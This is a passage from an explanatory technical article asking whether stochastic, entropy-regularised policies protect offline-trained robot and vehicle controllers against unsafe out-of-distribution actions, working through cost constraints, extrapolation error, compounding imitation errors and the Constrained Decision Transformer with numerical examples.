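# Stochastic policies and entropy regularisation as a defence against unsafe out-of-distribution actions in learned controllers

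## What are a constrained controller, a stochastic policy and entropy regularisation?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a machine by a rule derived from data rather than one written by an engineer. Many times a second, it reads the machine's state and returns a command. If the data are recordings of earlier driving or flying, the controller can return commands that the recordings don't cover, some of which are dangerous. One proposed defence is to make the controller choose its commands partly at random and give it a bonus during training for keeping its choices spread out. Such controllers belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the damage the program may do in the process.

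*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) provides 16 simulated environments for testing safe controllers. In one of them, a four-wheeled car has to drive as fast as it can down an avenue between two boundary lines. The *state* is what the controller receives at each time step, which for the car is seven numbers about its own body. The *action* is the command the controller returns, here a target wheel speed and a target steering angle. The *policy* is the rule for getting from state to action. The car can drive through the boundary lines, but it incurs a penalty when it does, as it does when it exceeds a speed limit.

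Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward and the cost for this task as

$$r_t = \|x_{t-1}-g\| - \|x_t-g\| + r_{\text{robot}}, \qquad c_t = \mathbf{1}(|y_t|>y_{\lim}) + \mathbf{1}(\|v_t\|>v_{\lim}).$$

Here $x$ is the car's position, $g$ a fictitious target point, $y$ the position across the avenue and $v$ the velocity. $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{robot}}$ is an extra term that depends on the type of robot. Over an episode (200 steps for the car), the distances in the reward cancel in pairs, leaving the starting distance to the target minus the final distance. A faster car therefore gets more reward, even above the speed limit. The cost only counts violations, so it is the same however far the car exceeds the limit.

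Reward and cost pull against each other, and the standard way to state the conflict is the *constrained Markov decision process*. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the full record of one episode, $R(\tau)$ for its summed reward and $C(\tau)$ for its summed cost. The task is to choose the policy $\pi$ so as to

$$\text{maximise}\ \ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]\ \ \text{while keeping}\ \ \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa.$$

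The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random starting position, any randomness in the physics, and the policy's own random draws. The number $\kappa$ is the *cost threshold*. Liu and colleagues set it to 10 by default, so the car may break a rule on one step in twenty, on average, and still count as safe. They report the *normalised cost*, which is the episode cost divided by the threshold. Any value above 1 is unsafe.

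When Gronauer trained the car on this task for reward alone, its cost was 19.4 times the limit. Two of the four algorithms that took the limit into account stayed under it, and each earned 23 per cent of the return from reward-only training.

### A limit on the average, or a rule without exceptions

Suppose one car speeds for ten steps in every episode. Another never speeds in 19 episodes out of 20, but speeds through all 200 steps of the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 10, and both satisfy the constraint. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) makes the general point that even the best solution of the constrained problem can include individual runs that break the rule. Where speeding increases reward, we should expect the best solution to reach the cost limit, because staying below it would mean giving up reward.

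That may be tolerable for wear on a gearbox. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass that it may release only on a stable surface. A single early release ruins the task, even if the average is good. Such constraints are called *hard*, or *state-wise*. If a function $h(s)$ is positive exactly when state $s$ breaks the rule, a hard constraint requires $h(s_t)\le 0$ at every step of every run.

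A limit on average cost becomes a hard limit when the threshold is zero. *FISAR* (2020) describes counting each violation as 1 and requiring a total of at most 0. A count is never negative, so its average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, however, that the threshold is usually above zero, which allows some average cost that a hard limit would forbid.

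A compromise is to require the machine to stay within its safe states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a suitable cost function can make an average limit imply this probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent. In the car example, costs are whole numbers, so an expected cost of at most 0.05 guarantees that at least 95 per cent of episodes have zero cost. The car that misbehaves in one episode out of twenty also has zero cost in 95 per cent of episodes, but its expected cost is 10.

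A controller that acts partly at random can meet a limit on average cost and still break a hard rule in most episodes. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of a violation at each step, independently of the other steps. Its expected cost over 200 steps is 2, a fifth of the threshold, but the chance that an episode contains at least one violation is $1-0.99^{200}$, about 87 per cent. According to Li and colleagues, in a system without random disturbances, a hard rule requires every action the controller could draw to be *viable*, meaning that the constraints can still be satisfied forever afterwards. A car heading for the line at full speed may have no viable action left, even though it has not yet crossed.

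### Training by trial and training from recordings

In classic reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial. The car drives, collects reward and cost, adjusts its policy and drives again. If its estimates wrongly rate a sharp turn as harmless, the car will probably make that turn sooner or later, incur the cost and correct the estimate. This is acceptable in a simulator, but trying out unknown actions on real roads is not an option, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They collected more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, including the car's run, so that others could train controllers without any trials.

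A collection like this is called an *offline dataset*, and the policy that produced it is the *behaviour policy*, which is often a mixture of many policies. For the 2023 experiments, Liu and colleagues recorded a learner as it learned by trial and error in simulation, while they gradually loosened its cost threshold (from 5 to 80 for the car). The recordings therefore range from cautious to reckless driving.

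Training from recordings avoids dangerous trials on the machine, but it also means that no trial can expose the learner's mistakes before deployment. The learner still has to evaluate *out-of-distribution actions*, which are rare or absent in the dataset for states like the current one. Its estimates for these actions can be badly wrong, a problem called *extrapolation error*.

### Deterministic and Gaussian policies

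A *deterministic policy* always gives the same action for the same input, so the same seven numbers produce the same wheel speed and steering angle. A *stochastic policy* gives a probability distribution over actions, from which the controller can draw one. For continuous commands, the distribution is usually a Gaussian, or bell curve. The network then outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each component of the action, and the program draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computes $a=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$.

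If a steering command runs from −1 to 1, with a mean $\mu$ of 0.2 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, about two thirds of the draws fall between 0.1 and 0.3. The centre of the distribution is the *mean action*, which for a plain Gaussian is also the *mode*, the most probable action. The controller can also execute $\mu$ every time instead of drawing an action, which makes it deterministic again.

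A Gaussian policy has a single peak, which limits the behaviour it can represent. If a post stands in the middle of the avenue, the car has to pass on the left or on the right. Li and colleagues observe that, in such cases, a single-peaked policy cannot cover both routes without also giving probability to the unsafe actions between them. The tails are also a problem because they never reach zero, so a Gaussian gives some probability to every range of actions, viable or not, unless the designer cuts it off.

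### Entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out the distribution is. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives the usual definition for continuous actions, the average of $-\log \pi(a|s)$ over actions drawn from the policy. If a typical draw lands where the probability density is low, the entropy is high. For a Gaussian with independent components the average works out as

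$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\!\left(2\pi e\,\sigma_i^2\right).$$

Suppose the car has the same $\sigma$ for wheel speed and steering, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The constant $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e)$ is 1.419, so each of the two components contributes $1.419+\ln\sigma$ to the policy's entropy. With $\sigma=0.1$, that is −0.884 per component and −1.77 in total. With $\sigma=0.5$, it is 0.726 and 1.45. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and its value depends on the units, so the useful figure is the difference, here 3.22, or $2\ln 5$ for a fivefold widening in two components.

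The formula does not include the mean $\mu$, so a policy centred on a safe steering angle has the same entropy as one centred on a turn across the line if their standard deviations are equal. Entropy therefore contains no information about which actions are safe, and any gain in safety must be indirect.

*Entropy regularisation* multiplies this number by a weight and adds it to whatever the training procedure maximises. The best-known example is soft actor-critic, a method of learning by trial. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, maximised

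$$J(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big],$$

where the *temperature* $\alpha$ sets the value of entropy relative to reward, and letting $\alpha$ go to zero recovers the ordinary objective. A policy that learns by imitating recorded actions can have the same bonus. Its weight is then the *entropy weight* $\lambda$.

Designers usually add the bonus to encourage exploration, because a policy with more spread tries more actions and so learns more about its surroundings. For instance, Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, use soft actor-critic to train a mobile robot's choice of intermediate goals, and they describe the entropy term as encouraging exploration. A separate controller is mainly responsible for avoiding obstacles, and it plans the robot's motion under explicit collision constraints. The exploration argument doesn't apply to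 offline training, where the car doesn't drive, at least until someone fine-tunes the policy by trial. Liu and colleagues instead add the bonus to keep the policy from overfitting its dataset and to make it more robust to approximation errors.

### Stochastic training, the entropy term and sampling

Designers decide separately whether to train a network to output a distribution, whether to add an entropy term to its objective, and whether to draw actions at random once the machine is in use. The entropy term and the random draw both require a distribution, but either can be used without the other.

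Gronauer trained Gaussian policies, shrank their noise towards zero on a fixed schedule, and tested them with the noise off. The schedule alone set the spread, so an entropy bonus could not have changed it. Haarnoja and colleagues trained with a learned spread and an entropy bonus, but executed the mean action in their tests because it generally earned more reward. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* likewise sets $\sigma$ to 0 at evaluation. Liu and colleagues' Constrained Decision Transformer has a Gaussian policy, trains with an entropy bonus, and draws each action at random from that policy during testing.

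Experiments tend to change several of these at once. Haarnoja and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with a deterministic variant on a simulated humanoid, with five runs of each, to see what randomness contributed. The deterministic variant's results differed far more from run to run. But it lacked both the entropy bonus and the learned spread, so the comparison does not show which of them steadied the training.

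The separation matters for safety. If the deployed car samples its actions, a bad mean need not determine every step, because some samples will differ from it. If the car always executes the mean, stochastic training or the entropy term can help only by having improved the mean during training.

The claim at issue is that out-of-distribution actions cause a controller trained on an offline dataset to violate its constraints less if its policy is stochastic and entropy-regularised than if its policy is deterministic. Liu and colleagues made this claim in the 2023 Constrained Decision Transformer paper. They offer their explanation as a conjecture and acknowledge that the method lacks rigorous theoretical guarantees of safety.

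## Why does a learned policy choose actions its data do not cover?

Making a policy stochastic can only help against failures caused at least partly by its being deterministic. A controller trained offline can choose an unsafe, unsupported action for at least four reasons. It may overestimate the action's value, have learned too little about where violations occur, or average two good manoeuvres into a bad one. Its small errors can also lead it into states that the recordings do not contain.

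### Maximising an estimate picks out its errors

Many offline methods learn a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. They train it on recorded steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. Training pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later reward. The recording supplies $r$ and $s'$, but not $\pi(s')$, which is what the policy under training would do next. Perhaps no recorded driver ever did that in such a state. The network returns a number for it anyway, and that number goes into the target.

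Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and traced them to several causes. The most obvious is that the dataset may contain nothing close to the action. When outcomes are partly random, a finite dataset also misrepresents their probabilities. Even when there is enough data, training weights each action by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the estimates can be poor for the actions that the new policy is more likely to choose.

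Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours overestimated actions, even when the estimation errors average zero. Suppose one recorded steering action is worth 10 and the learner estimates its value exactly. Ten unrecorded actions are each worth 9, and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of these ten estimates averages 10.54. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimate therefore picks an unrecorded action 82 per cent of the time, and loses one unit of value each time it does.

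The target then passes the error back to earlier states. If every such maximum is 0.5 too high and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the overestimates add up to $0.99\times0.5/0.01$, or about 50.

This optimism can be useful when a controller learns by trial, because it encourages exploration. But Fujimoto and colleagues point out that nothing corrects it when the dataset is fixed.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" (Fujimoto et al., 2019) demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy to maximise a learned value. In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm learned side by side from the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The other copy did worse in every trial, although it differed only in its starting parameters and in that its choices were never tried on the robot. More varied data did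 not solve the problem, as a learner given a million steps recorded with strong random noise still had unstable value estimates and performed poorly. When a learner was given a million steps from an expert, it soon moved to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

These experiments measured reward and had no safety constraints, but the same mechanism applies to costs. A constrained learner looks for actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, so it favours actions whose cost it underestimates.

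The problem also occurs when commands are discrete. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods trained on data from a single behaviour policy in Atari games, where the controller chooses from a short list of buttons. Most of the methods did worse than the policy that produced the data. The best methods also had stable value estimates.

How far can an estimate go wrong near a recorded action? Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for an idealised, very wide neural network. If an unrecorded action lies within distance $\epsilon$ of a recorded one, the two value estimates differ by at most

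$$C\left(\sqrt{m\,\epsilon}+2\epsilon\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two state-action vectors. At small distances the square root dominates, so an action has to be a hundred times closer for the bound to be ten times tighter. The bound also concerns only the estimate. The true cost can jump between neighbouring actions, when one leaves the car just inside the boundary line and the other just across it.

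Fujimoto and colleagues found that, in a finite system without randomness, the dataset gives exact values for a policy, with no extrapolation error, if and only if the policy takes only recorded actions in recorded states. They therefore kept the policy close to the data, which is a different defence from adding randomness. The Constrained Decision Transformer learns by imitating recorded actions and does not maximise a learned value, so it largely avoids this problem.

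### Few violations in the data, poor estimates of danger

A dataset of careful driving contains little information about where driving becomes unsafe. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe robotics data collected by an operator who stops the robot whenever it approaches an obstacle. The recording ends in a state that breaks no rule, but from which the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. A learner trained only on zero costs treats this state like any other.

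Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that learning by trial can produce the same shortage. As a policy becomes safer, it generates fewer violations to learn from, so its estimate of danger gets worse and the policy becomes less safe again. They call this the *safety paradox*.

Their analysis uses a danger score $F(s)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma=0.99$, a certain violation in ten steps scores 0.90, and a state from which the policy never violates scores 0. Let $\hat F$ be the average of $\gamma^N$ over $K$ trial runs from the same state. For states from which the policy will eventually break the rule, Yang and colleagues prove that

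$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat F-F}{F}\right|\le\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}},$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so $\mu_N$ rises. A second theorem shows that $\sigma_N$ does not fall, and generally rises, under some conditions. The state must be far from a violation, for instance, and each policy must be at least as likely as not to move closer at every step.

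For $K=100$, the bound on the relative error is about 2 per cent if violations come after 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It is about 760 per cent if they come after 200 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The estimate does seem to be worse in the second case. If $N$ follows a gamma distribution with these means and standard deviations, the actual root-mean-square error rises from about 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. The bound alone doesn't prove this, because it is loose. With more runs, the actual error shrinks towards zero, but the second term of the bound doesn't change.

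Late in training, violations made up less than 1 per cent of the stored data in nearly all of the 14 simulated tasks, and episode costs still spiked occasionally. Yang and colleagues added a second policy to find violations in the simulator, without increasing the total amount of data. Violations became about ten times as common in most tasks, errors in the danger estimate clustered more tightly around zero, and episode costs fell close to zero.

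Both versions of their learner used soft actor-critic, so a stochastic policy and an entropy bonus did not produce enough violations without a policy that searched for them.

This cycle can't occur with an offline dataset, because its contents are fixed, but the dataset can have the same shortage from the start. Xue and colleagues tested the extreme case by deleting every violation from the datasets for 17 simulated tasks, so any violation by the trained controllers happened in a kind of state that their training data did not contain.

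| Method | Average normalised cost | Average normalised reward | Tasks on which it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of recorded actions | 4.44 | 0.36 | 0 of 17 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 7.84 | 0.57 | 1 of 17 |
| FISOR, an offline method for hard constraints | 10.70 | 0.50 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with generated violations | 0.60 | 0.14 | 15 of 17 |

The Constrained Decision Transformer, which has a stochastic policy and an entropy bonus by design, exceeded the threshold nearly eightfold. It also had a higher cost than plain imitation, but it earned more reward, and the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the higher cost to the entropy term. The result does show that the defence, as its designers built it, does not make up for a lack of violations in the data.

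The last row comes closer to isolating the cause. Xue and colleagues had a language model write a deliberately cautious cost function from a verbal description of the rule, and they checked it against 100 held-out violations. They then used a learned model of the robot's motion to simulate runs that ended in violations. With this information, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, but its reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14, so some of the improvement may come from general caution.

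One task shows how missing violations lead to unsupported actions. A four-legged robot had to run around a circle without crossing a boundary on either side. Without examples of crossings, FISOR's danger estimate could not distinguish recorded states near the boundary from harmless ones. The policy followed the reward and took the robot outside the region the data covered and across the boundary. With the simulated violations, the estimate rated states near the boundary as dangerous, and the robot stayed inside.

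### Averaging two good manoeuvres into a bad one

Imitation can go wrong even when every recorded action is safe. Return to the post in the middle of the avenue, and let the action be a sideways shift in metres. Half of the recorded drivers passed on the left, with an action of −1, and half passed on the right, with +1. The usual way to train a deterministic imitator is to minimise the squared difference between its output $a$ and the recorded actions. Here the average squared error is

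$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2=a^2+1,$$

which is smallest at $a=0$. The trained car drives straight into the post. No recorded driver chose 0, and collecting more recordings of the same kind would not change the answer.

A Gaussian policy trained to make the recorded actions as probable as possible minimises

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\mu^2+1}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The best $\mu$ is again 0 for every $\sigma$, so an entropy bonus raises $\sigma$ without changing $\mu$. If the car executes its mean action, it still hits the post every time.

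Drawing the action at random helps somewhat. Suppose the car hits the post if it shifts by less than 0.5 metres and crosses the boundary if it shifts by more than 1.5 metres. Without an entropy bonus, the fitted Gaussian has $\sigma=1$. It hits the post on 38 per cent of draws and crosses the boundary on 13 per cent, which leaves 48 per cent safe. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts collisions to 20 per cent but raises boundary crossings to 45 per cent, which leaves only 35 per cent safe. The best width is about 0.95, and it still makes only 48 per cent of draws safe.

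A distribution with two peaks is much safer. If half of the probability is in a Gaussian around −1 and half in one around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 1.2 per cent of draws are unsafe. The mean is still 0, so the controller has to draw an action or take one of the peaks rather than use the mean. A deterministic controller that always passes on the left would also avoid the post, because the problem comes from averaging the two alternatives.

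But a swerve usually takes several steps. If the car draws afresh from the two-peaked distribution at each of ten steps, and its position does not affect later draws, its average shift is less than 0.5 metres in 88 per cent of runs. In practice, its position does affect later draws, because recordings made slightly left of centre mostly continue to the left. The controller can also choose a short sequence of actions at once, which is called *action chunking*.

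Engineers usually justify richer policies by the need to represent several strategies for the same task. One example is the *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into an action in small steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the way small errors grow can make such policies helpful even if the expert follows only one strategy, without any randomness.

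### Small errors that compound

A policy trained to imitate an expert driver never steers exactly as the expert does. A slight error puts the car in a state slightly different from any in the recordings, where the policy's next action is likely to be a little worse and to take the car further from the recorded states. The data cover the path the expert took but may contain no examples of getting back to it.

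This would seem harmless in a *stable* system, where disturbances die out. Simchowitz and colleagues study a strong version of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially with time. They assume the machine is stable in this sense both on its own and under the expert's control. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner receives $n$ recorded runs but doesn't know the machine's dynamics, and it cannot experiment or ask the expert for more runs.

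They call a policy *simple* if its mean action varies smoothly with the state and any noise around the mean has the same distribution in every state. Smooth deterministic policies are simple, and so are Gaussian policies with a smooth mean and a fixed $\sigma$. Their main theorem constructs a family of stable systems for which imitation looks easy. Some simple policy has an error of order $\epsilon_n$ on the states the expert visits, where $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as a power of $n$. But for every training method that returns simple policies, at least one system in the family produces an error in use of at least

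$$C\min\left\{1.05^H\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steeply the mean action may change, and $M$ limits how sharply it may bend. Over 200 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 17,000, so the cap on the right will often apply first. More data help very little. For example, if $\epsilon_n$ is proportional to $1/n$, doubling the number of recordings allows only 14 more steps before the growing term reaches the same size.

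The result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as imitation, because it restricts the form of the policy but not the training method. However, it is a worst-case result, so it proves that such systems exist but does not show that a car on an avenue is one of them.

A simplified version with a single number as its state shows where the growth comes from. Let $x_t$ be the deviation from the expert's path, and let

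$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action, $\rho$ is 1.1, and $\xi$ is either +1 or −1. The expert never deviates, so the recordings do not reveal the sign. Close to the path, any smooth deterministic policy with the right action on the path behaves like $u=kx$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.1+k$ or by $-1.1+k$, depending on $\xi$. Choosing $k=-1.1$ removes the deviation at once if $\xi$ is +1, but multiplies it by −2.2 if $\xi$ is −1. No choice of $k$ makes both factors smaller than 1.1 in size.

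This small system is unstable without control, whereas the full proof uses two-dimensional systems that settle when the controller does nothing. But doing nothing would imitate the expert poorly, and any smooth policy that matches the expert on the recorded states destabilises one of two systems that cannot be told apart using the recordings.

#### Which policies escape

Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of the restrictions makes this construction fail. A time-varying policy can apply $u=-\rho x$ on odd steps and $u=\rho x$ on even ones, so one of the two cancels the deviation whatever the sign of $\xi$. A policy with memory can infer $\xi$ from the effect of its last action. A deterministic policy that isn't smooth can alternate between the two responses according to the size of the deviation, in ever narrower bands near zero, so that the deviation never exceeds a fixed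 multiple of its starting value.

A stochastic policy can choose $\rho x$ or $-\rho x$ with equal probability at each step. One choice reduces the deviation to zero, and the other multiplies it by 2.2. After ten steps, 1,023 runs in 1,024 are back on the path, while the remaining one has a deviation about 2,700 times as large as at the start. The average size of the deviation still grows by 10 per cent per step. The policy has moved nearly all of the error into rare runs, which may satisfy a limit on average cost but can still break a limit that applies to every run.

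The noise in this policy grows with the deviation, so it isn't simple. A Gaussian policy with mean 0 and standard deviation $|x|$ could do something similar. In the example, its typical (geometric mean) growth factor is 0.87 per step for either sign, so most deviations shrink, although their average size grows by 24 per cent per step. An entropy bonus gives no particular reason for the spread to take this form, because it rewards spread everywhere, including on the expert's path, where the escape needs none.

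A further theorem covers all Gaussian policies with smooth means, including those whose spread varies with the state, along with most mixtures. It again shows exponential growth, but only up to a lower ceiling, which shrinks more slowly than $\epsilon_n$ as the data increase. Its measure of performance also gives extra weight to rare, large failures. Policies whose spread varies may therefore do better than simple ones, but the theorem doesn't establish that a trained one will.

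If the machine being controlled may be unstable, the error of any learned policy can, in the worst case, double at every step until it reaches a ceiling. This holds even if the policy is random, non-smooth or has memory. The result requires a state with enough dimensions, about 48 for a run of 200 steps.

Recordings that cover more states directly help a deterministic imitator. The bound on its error grows only in proportion to $H$ if the expert can correct disturbances, the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, and the imitator is smooth and reasonably accurate on the recorded states. Adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection is one way to spread out the states, and the deployed policy can still be deterministic.

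Simchowitz and colleagues also ran imitators on one of their constructed systems. Ordinary imitation with squared error performed worse in use as training went on, even though its error on held-out expert data kept falling. Diffusion policies did better, and executing blocks of four or eight actions improved them further. Purely random actions beat all the learned policies, because the system settles by itself and the test measured deviation in only one direction. This result shows that the growing errors came from the imitator's own feedback.

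### What depends on a deterministic policy

Stochastic policies, like deterministic ones, can favour actions whose value is overestimated. An entropy-regularised policy that maximises a learned value $Q$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. If two actions are equally good but the learner overestimates one by 2, that action is 7.4 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10 it is only 1.2 times as likely, but a real difference of 2 would have the same small effect. The shortage of recorded violations is not limited to deterministic policies either, as it affected stochastic, entropy-regularised learners both in learning by trial and offline.

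Averaging and compounding errors depend only partly on the policy being deterministic. If demonstrators pass a post on both sides, a deterministic imitator trained on squared error will average their actions and hit the post. A smooth deterministic imitator can let small errors grow exponentially. In both cases, some other deterministic policy avoids the failure, and a Gaussian policy of fixed width does not. A distribution with more than one peak helps, as does noise that changes with the state in the right way.

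## How is an entropy-regularised stochastic policy trained from recorded data?

The entropy term in the Constrained Decision Transformer comes from soft actor-critic, via the 2022 Online Decision Transformer. Both earlier methods used entropy largely to make a controller explore.

### From an exploration bonus to an entropy floor

Soft actor-critic is hard to tune because its performance depends on the size of the reward relative to the entropy bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the policy became almost uniform and failed to exploit the reward when rewards were relatively small, while large rewards made it nearly deterministic and it stopped exploring too early. The right balance also shifts during training as the policy learns to collect more reward.

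Later that year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) set a minimum for the policy's average entropy instead of fixing the temperature. The algorithm raises the temperature when entropy is below the minimum and lowers it when entropy is above. Because the minimum applies to an average over states, the policy can stay nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and spread out elsewhere. The paper used a minimum of −1 per component of the action.

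The other ancestor is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next action from the last few steps of a run, and has no value function. Each step in the input includes the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step to the end of the recorded run. The network therefore learns which actions accompanied high and low returns, and at deployment the designer enters a high return as the target. The original version is deterministic and trains on squared error.

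A deterministic controller tries nothing new, which is a problem for anyone who wants to improve it by trial after offline training. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, therefore gave the network a Gaussian output, with one final layer for the mean and another for the logarithm of the variance. Write $o$ for everything the network reads and $\theta$ for its weights. Their training problem is

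$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(a|o)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot|o))\right]\ge\beta.$$

The term $-\log\pi$ is small when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. The entropy floor $\beta$ is set to −1 per action component, following soft actor-critic. Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the network to reduce $-\log\pi-\lambda H$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy. The other raises the entropy weight $\lambda$ if entropy is below the floor and lowers it if entropy is above, but never below zero.

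Soft actor-critic balances entropy against reward, whereas the objective here balances it against the fit to the recorded actions. According to Zheng and colleagues, $\lambda$ controls how far the policy may depart from the recorded actions during offline training, and the entropy term encourages exploration only once the controller is collecting its own data.

The experiments measured reward but not safety costs. On eight simulated locomotion datasets, the normalised scores totalled 555 after offline training and 605 after a further 200,000 steps of trial and error. When a deterministic version was fine-tuned on Hopper, the one-legged robot, its performance deteriorated as training continued, while the stochastic version remained stable. This is good evidence that a stochastic policy helps with learning by trial and error, but not that it helps with purely offline training.

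### The Constrained Decision Transformer

Liu and colleagues kept the Gaussian output and the entropy term, and added a *cost-to-go*, the total cost from the current step to the end of the run. At each step, the network reads up to ten steps of target rewards, target costs, states and past actions, and returns a mean and a variance for each component of the next action. A user who wants 80 units of reward with at most 10 violations sets the target reward to 80 and the target cost to 10.

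The loss is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(a|o)-\lambda H[\pi_\theta(\cdot|o)]\right],$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the dataset. It has the same form as the network update in the Online Decision Transformer, but without an explicit floor. In Liu and colleagues' pseudocode, $\lambda$ is a setting that stays constant during training. They don't give its value in their list of settings, which makes it hard to tell how much spread the term added in their experiments.

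In use, the designer enters a target reward and a target cost, and the controller draws an action from the Gaussian. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost received from the targets. If the car starts with targets of 90 and 10, then earns 0.5 and commits one violation, the next targets are 89.5 and 9. The machine therefore has to measure its reward and cost while it runs. An eleventh violation would make the target cost negative. No recorded run has a negative cost-to-go, so from then on the network would receive inputs unlike any in its training data.

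The designer can change the cost limit without retraining the controller. But because the controller imitates its data, its behaviour stays close to what the data contains. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints*, observe that the controller often cannot "stitch", meaning produce policies better than those in the dataset.

Liu and colleagues use a stochastic policy first because a deterministic one may be more prone to out-of-distribution actions due to systematic bias, and its errors can then compound into constraint violations. They also want to be able to fine-tune the policy later by trial and error, and they expect the entropy term to make it robust. *CORMA* (2026), which describes a successor, also gives robustness as the term's purpose.

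The earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite for the robustness argument supports it less than it seems to, because that work concerns policies that maximise reward and entropy together. There, a wide distribution centred close to a danger loses reward, so training pushes the centre away. The loss above contains no such penalty, because reward and cost enter only as inputs to the network.

### Relabelling impossible targets

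The method's other safety component changes the data. A designer can easily enter targets that no recorded run achieved together, such as a very high reward at a very low cost. The network then has to prioritise one target, and nothing in the loss makes it choose the cost target.

Liu and colleagues therefore add examples of impossible targets to the dataset before training. They pick a cost limit at random and a reward higher than any recorded run achieved at that cost. Then they find the run with the highest reward among those within the limit, and copy it with new labels. Suppose the target is a reward of 120 at a cost of 10, and the best run within that limit earned 90 at a cost of 8. The program adds 30 to every return-to-go in the copy and 2 to every cost-to-go, and leaves the states and actions unchanged. A network trained on many such copies learns to respond to an impossible target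 by imitating the best run that respects the cost limit.

Liu and colleagues raised the target reward while holding the target cost fixed. A version without relabelling eventually exceeded its cost limit, while the full version stayed within it.

Relabelling depends on the recorded runs being representative. It would treat a reckless run that happened to incur little cost as an excellent example to copy. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues either copy runs sampled from around the best one or delete isolated runs with unusual combinations of reward and cost. They tested each remedy by falsely labelling between 0.1 and 2 per cent of a drone dataset's high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward. The drone stayed within its cost threshold in nine of the ten tests. It exceeded the threshold when the deletion method was used with 2 per cent of those runs mislabelled, reaching a normalised cost of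 1.32.

### What the entropy term does to the Gaussian

For one component of the action, the loss works out as

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\ln\sigma^2+\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

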